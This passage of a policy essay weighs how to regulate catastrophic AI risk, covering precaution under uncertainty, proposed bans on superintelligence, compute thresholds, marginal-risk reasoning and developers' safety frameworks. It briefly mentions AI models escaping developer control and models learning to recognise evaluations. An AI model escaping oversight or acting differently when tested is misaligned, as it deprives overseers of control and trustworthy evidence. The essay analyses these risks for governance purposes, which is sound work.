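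The remaining objection is that the threats are speculative. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, an American technology industry group, which opposed a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The group said the bill would make developers write "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok" with no basis in reality. The incidents of 2026 contradict the claim that such threats have no basis at all. Opponents can still argue that the evidence for extinction risk is much weaker than the evidence for ordinary cybercrime, and that rules should reflect the difference.

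### Acting before the evidence arrives

Sunstein (2024) explains that waiting is attractive because research can, over time, turn ignorance into uncertainty and uncertainty into measurable risk. Until 2023, official guidance allowed American regulators to postpone a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs of its own. Ideally, a regulator would compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but Sunstein points out that this is seldom possible because the regulator lacks the information that waiting is meant to provide.

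The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early and acting too late are not equally easy to correct. A government can repeal a useless testing requirement, even if companies have wasted money on it, but nobody can recall published model weights. Entrenched rules can also do lasting damage, for example if officials and companies keep relying on a test that models have learned to recognise.

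Regulators can make this dilemma less severe by choosing precautions that produce evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the economist Alan Randall's proposal to require less evidence for a precaution if it is likely to reveal more about the threat. By this reasoning, regulators could require incident reports, outside evaluations and gradual release on fairly weak evidence, but would need much stronger evidence for a permanent ban.

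The burden of proof also affects how quickly evidence arrives. If a product counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its maker may avoid looking for dangers, whereas a maker that must show that its product is safe before selling it has a reason to investigate. This is a good argument for putting the burden on AI developers, even if the standard of proof is modest.

Waiting also makes some measures harder to take later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, training the same model would take 1/243 as much computing power after five years. If a government waited until the danger was obvious, many more organisations might be able to create it, using hardware that is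 much harder to monitor.

### Does international law oblige states to regulate?

Druzin and colleagues argue that the precautionary principle and human rights law together already oblige states to regulate AI development before anyone has proved that AI threatens humanity with extinction, although no treaty deals specifically with that threat. They reason that the probability of extinction is unknown but generally accepted to be above zero. The precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, does not let states use that uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, and human rights law requires states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it.

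The weakest step in the argument is the claim about the principle's legal status. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. In 2003 Sunstein quoted legal scholars who thought it might have become binding custom but found opinion divided. He also quoted an American official who had compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. In *What Price Safety?* (2002), Majone expected the European Commission's promotion of it as a general principle of international law to fail or backfire, though he accepted a limited role for it where irreversible damage is imminent.

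A probability above zero is also not enough to trigger the precautionary principle, because almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster and the EU courts require more than conjecture. The argument is stronger if it begins with the evidence that the threat is realistic. The best-known statements of the principle concern the environment, but human rights law helps extend the argument to threats to people, because the right to life covers any such threat that is serious.

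Druzin and colleagues complain that existing rules, including the AI Act, do not address extinction directly. The EU's Code of Practice partly meets this objection, since its signatories must assess loss of control, but signing is voluntary and few states have anything similar.

Even if states have this duty to mitigate the threat, it could require every feasible safeguard or only enough to bring the risk below a limit. A court might find that a state which did nothing had broken the law, but it would have little basis for choosing between two states that had both acted.

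### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the work has firm public support and most scientists agree that it will proceed "safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

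The statement applies an accepted limit to risk, although it looks like an attempt to eliminate it. Development must stop until somebody shows that it is safe enough, and may then continue. A rule to reduce risk as far as possible would instead let developers proceed now with the best available safeguards, or never let them proceed if abstaining counted as a safeguard. Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures.

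The burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence, so the ban stays in place while uncertainty remains, as it does for an unapproved medicine.

"Safely and controllably" is too vague to set a limit on risk. Bengio wants scientists to find out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which is close to zero risk. Russell's phrase "adequate safety measures" suggests a more lenient limit. Two signatories could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about lifting the ban.

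Public support is a separate requirement and has little to do with measuring risk. Voters could refuse a safe superintelligence because it would take their jobs. One signatory, in *The perpetual technological cage*, reports signing for reasons of fairness, because without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits. The requirement answers the objection that companies impose a risk on people who never accepted it. It does not specify which public has to agree, or how to measure its agreement.

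In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but the poll does not show that, because a person can want more regulation and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

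### From a sentence to a ban

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe how a prohibition could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored. The coalition would also restrict research that makes AI more capable and inspect large collections of AI chips. People could keep using existing models.

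The proposed ban sets a deliberately low limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a model, because nobody knows how much computing power it would take to create superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. The ban would therefore stop companies from training ordinary new frontier models as well as superintelligence.

The scope of a ban matters for Gardiner's condition about gains. Many signatories argue that specialised AI could provide the benefits people want, such as better medicine, without superintelligence. If so, a ban on superintelligence alone would sacrifice relatively few benefits, but one that also covered new general-purpose models would sacrifice many more, even with the exceptions that Scher and colleagues propose for safe, specialised systems. They admit that their plan would give up useful abilities, impose costs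 on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider the alternative worse.

Their main argument is that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. However, in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks, so most gave a lower figure. The argument does not depend on the 10% estimate, because even a chance of 1 in 1,000 would be far too high by the standards of nuclear regulation. Only people who think the risk is extremely small can reject the conclusion by disputing the probability.

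### What evidence could lift the ban?

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with its developers' goals, and would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project would carry out the development.

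The risk can be high even when most scientists agree that it is low. Suppose 95% of experts put the chance of extinction at one in a million and 5% put it at 1 in 10. Most people would call that a broad consensus, but the average estimate is about 1 in 200. Whoever lifts the ban would need to know why the minority disagrees and whether it has found a flaw that the majority missed.

The evidence is also hard to get, because nobody can test a superintelligence before building one. Researchers could use weaker models to check whether their theories predict failures and whether their methods find faults that other researchers have planted. Success would justify more confidence, but a method that controls a weaker model may fail on one that understands the method better than the researchers do.

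Medicine deals with a similar problem by testing drugs in the laboratory, then on people under supervision, and by monitoring the drugs' effects after approval. An AI regulator could similarly permit a slightly more capable model only after safety methods had worked as predicted on the previous one, and stop at the first unexpected result. But an unsafe drug in a trial harms mainly the participants, while an AI that escaped its developer's control could harm anyone.

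Permitting development step by step would require an exception to the statement's ban once the next step might produce superintelligence. Without that exception, the proof would have to come entirely from theory and weaker systems. If scientists concluded that such evidence could never be enough, the ban would be permanent in practice, and its supporters would have to defend giving up whatever only superintelligence could provide.

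## When several developers compete

A limit on risk, or a duty to reduce it, can apply to each company's models separately or to all companies' models together. The choice matters because when one developer stops at its own limit, its rivals can continue. If less careful companies take over its customers and researchers, the world may be no safer, or less safe.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this argument to explain why it no longer promises to keep its models' risk acceptable whatever its rivals do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

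### The argument in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's new model would have a 4 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that three rivals have models with a chance of 8 in 10,000 each. The total yearly risk would be about 28 in 10,000. The careful developer's own limit is 1 in 10,000, so bounding requires it to stop. How much stopping changes the total depends on how the rivals respond.

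| Rivals' combined risk if the careful developer stops | Total if it proceeds | Total if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 24 to 30 in 10,000 | 28 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |
| Stays at 24 in 10,000 | 28 in 10,000 | 24 in 10,000 |
| Falls from 24 to 18 in 10,000 | 28 in 10,000 | 18 in 10,000 |

In the first case, a developer that wants to minimise the world's risk should proceed, even though keeping its own risk below a limit would mean stopping. Stopping increases the total risk only if the rivals' risk then rises by more than the careful developer's model would have added. In the second case, the rivals carry on as before, and stopping cuts the total by a seventh.

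### Would the rivals continue?

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year would therefore probably fall behind its competitors.

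However, Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). OpenAI has also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described this as harmful to its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)).

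These responses suggest that some companies would slow down if they expected the others to do the same, although it is easy to express support and a pause can be short. If some would, the premise that rivals will continue is partly self-fulfilling, because each company's refusal to stop gives the others their reason to continue.

### Does a careful developer make the world safer?

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's existence reduces the overall risk from AI. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. They also compete with it for staff, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and calls this a "Race to the Top".

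He also admits that the effect is stronger for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are inadequate, the first race does not make up for the second. Mowshowitz adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks it works less well. A developer that lost its lead by keeping to a limit would therefore lose only part of its good influence.

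The claim that a developer must stay at the frontier to do safety research is also weaker than it sounds. In the September essay, Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A company could study those models for some time without training a more capable one. It might have trouble paying for the work if customers left for better models, but governments or foundations could help fund it.

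Nobody has measured how much a careful developer lowers its rivals' risk or speeds them up. The recruiting story comes from the head of the company that benefits from it. Even if it is accurate, it is better evidence that companies changed what they say to candidates than that the chance of a catastrophe changed.

### Can the developer judge this fairly?

Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for it to slow down. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Someone in that position can be sincere and still find it easy to believe that the world is safer if the company continues.

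Any developer can use the same argument. If each of four companies believes that it is the most careful, at least three are wrong, but all four will proceed. The errors also don't cancel out, because a company that wrongly thinks its presence helps will release its model even if another company is too modest and leaves the market.

Anthropic has adopted some checks on its own judgement. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing and its own efforts to get governments to act. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy need the agreement of both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission.

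These checks make it harder to use the argument casually, but everyone who decides is still part of Anthropic's own governance. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The company does not have to act on the reviewers' comments.

A company can also change its policy before the policy becomes inconvenient. In a discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees describing the earlier policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so changing it did not necessarily break a promise. But an outsider who relied on it as a fixed limit would have been mistaken.

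### Marginal risk and the French railways

The argument from competition depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline, rather than on absolute risk, which is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. A developer can measure it without knowing how many terrorists there are, for example by giving one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets with a laboratory task.

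French railway engineers have long used a similar comparison. Under a rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"), a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. A driverless metro line may therefore be harder to evacuate than an older line if it makes up for this by being safer in other ways. Under this rule, engineers don't have to name an acceptable number of deaths.

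The railway rule works because the older lines have accident records and the public already accepts the risk of travelling on them. The rule also requires the new system to be no more dangerous than the old one, so standards can stay the same or improve. Frontier AI has no such record, and nobody has established that the risk from existing models is acceptable. Companies that use marginal risk also often ask how much danger a model adds to the danger already there, which is a more lenient test.

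The category of "similarly safe or safer" models in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is the part of AI practice closest to the railway rule. A developer whose model qualifies has lighter duties. For example, it does not have to give outside evaluators access to the model's most capable versions. METR's sample also drops the requirement for strong theft protection if a model is less capable than one anybody can download. This is a sensible use of marginal risk, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

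The same reasoning applies to misuse when criminals can switch between models. If a free model already gives them equally good help with a cyberattack, a second model adds little risk. The reasoning does not apply to loss of control, because two models that might each escape their developers' control are separate dangers, and the existence of one does not make the other safer.

An exchange about the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* shows how misleading a small marginal risk can be. The post argues that with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives the counterexample of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then 99.2%. Without one of them it would be 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total.

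The reply's arithmetic is right, but each developer's share looks small only because the other two have already made a catastrophe nearly certain. If each developer had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3%, and each would add almost a full percentage point. So when the dangers are independent, a developer can justify its risk as a small addition only if catastrophe is already very likely.

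### When the baseline moves

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look acceptable while absolute risk keeps rising.

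Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack was 10 in 100,000 before modern AI, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 5 in 100,000. Three companies then release six models, one after another. The figures are invented.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards, in 100,000 | Added to models already available | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first | 14 | 4 | 4 |
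| Company B's first | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Company C's first | 23 | 5 | 13 |
| Company A's second | 27 | 4 | 17 |
| Company B's second | 32 | 5 | 22 |
| Company C's second | 36 | 4 | 26 |

All six models pass with a post-AI baseline, although the yearly chance has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,800. Only the first model passes with the fixed 2023 baseline. None of the six assessments would show the overall rise unless somebody compared the current risk with its starting level.

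A fixed baseline can overstate the effect of releasing one model. Once Company B has published its model's weights, keeping a similar model from Company A off the market prevents few attacks, but a 2023 baseline would still attribute to Company A's model the help that criminals can already get from Company B's. Developers could report the added risk relative to both the 2023 baseline and the AI models already available. The comparison with available models is useful for deciding whether withholding one model would help, and the comparison with 2023 for deciding whether the industry as a whole has added too much risk.

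### What three companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all take competitors into account in their safety frameworks. According to GovAI, the basic idea is that a company may weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, because doing so would add little risk.

| Company | Test of its own models | If rivals are less careful |
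|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks | May rely on marginal risk, with the approval of its board and trust if this is decisive |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | May lower its safeguards if it announces this, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully and it remains more protective than the rival |
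| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Managers must find the safety case for a dangerous ability adequate before general release | May make its own measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |

Anthropic has changed its test the most. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and the company committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level of ability (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The policy therefore aimed to keep risk below a limit, although Anthropic set that limit itself. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed weaker safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

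The third version, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations still resemble bounding. For example, a developer whose model could help people with basic training make biological weapons should have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its own decisions, it weighs risks against benefits, which is neither bounding nor minimising.

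Anthropic makes one firmer promise. If it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because rivals are only a few months apart, the promise may lapse quickly or never take effect.

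OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 revision introduced the present test and the clause about competitors. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, after the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its Astra model was close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents such safeguards as a guide to how fast the company develops its models. Reaching the "Critical" threshold later changed the conditions of Astra's release but did not prevent it.

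Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025. The September revision added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. In these reviews, the company must show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, which is an accepted limit but not a numerical one.

OpenAI's clause about competitors is the most carefully limited of the three. If every developer adopted it and followed it, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards, because each would need a rival that was already less careful. But a single company without such a clause could weaken its safeguards first, and the others could then follow. The clauses are also hard to apply because they depend on how well a rival's safeguards work, which companies seldom reveal in full.

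None of the three companies states an acceptable probability of catastrophe. A November update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found no clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or for linking a model's abilities to them. All three companies have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose test for acceptable risk covers the risks from a signatory's own models. Anthropic's policy leaves such legal requirements to separate documents, so the company may have to apply a stricter test in Europe than the one in its policy.

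### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided to require better alignment, and better protection of the model's weights against theft, than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the decision.

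This resembles bounding, since Anthropic set a standard, found that it fell short, and stopped one activity until it met the standard. The pause is also some evidence against the view that a company in a race cannot wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close competitors are to each other.

The six-week delay probably has a tiny effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive worldwide. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that it postpones them by a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the figure. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

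Anthropic's stated aim was to make one model safer and harder to steal, and the estimate does not measure that. Two or three days would be a poor result if the aim were to give the world more time. But if the six weeks prevent the theft of the weights, they could be well worthwhile even with no effect on the general pace.

Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and he wants the law to make all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the delays would be about two weeks for AI research and four weeks for office work.

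Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent confirmation. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which would be only slightly less capable. In September, Amodei hoped that slower progress would gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, but on these estimates his proposed waiting period would gain far less.

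### A limit that binds every developer

If a government applied the same limit to every developer in its territory, a careful company could stop without losing its market to less careful ones. In the example with four developers, a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each would reduce the total from 28 to at most 4 in 10,000. No developer would have to guess how its rivals would respond, or whether its presence did more good than harm. The regulator would still have to limit the accumulated risk from all of them.

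Companies cannot easily create such a limit themselves. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult and need government support. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. It would start with how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass. Amodei wants governments to be able to block the release and internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees. He expects many contested judgement calls but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

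A shared limit also needs a shared way of estimating risk. If one company's assessors count only attacks that have already happened and another's also count attacks that experts consider plausible, the same limit will be much stricter for the second company. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends that third parties judge every developer's safety arguments, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence as well as their rules.

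The argument from competition also applies to countries. If American developers are at most a year ahead of Chinese ones, a strict American limit could hold the American developers back for about a year before China caught up. The United States would then face the choice that Anthropic describes for a single company. A national limit also does little about models whose weights are published abroad, because anyone can download them.

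Amodei and Lifland disagree about how serious this is. Amodei thinks a complete halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and would resume it, slowly, only if negotiations failed.

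An agreement would be useful only if each side could check that the other was keeping to it. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Amodei presents this as the main way to verify promises to slow down. China and the United States would each have to give the other comparable access to laboratories it regards as important to its security. Without that access, each government would have to guess whether its rival had stopped, as companies do now.
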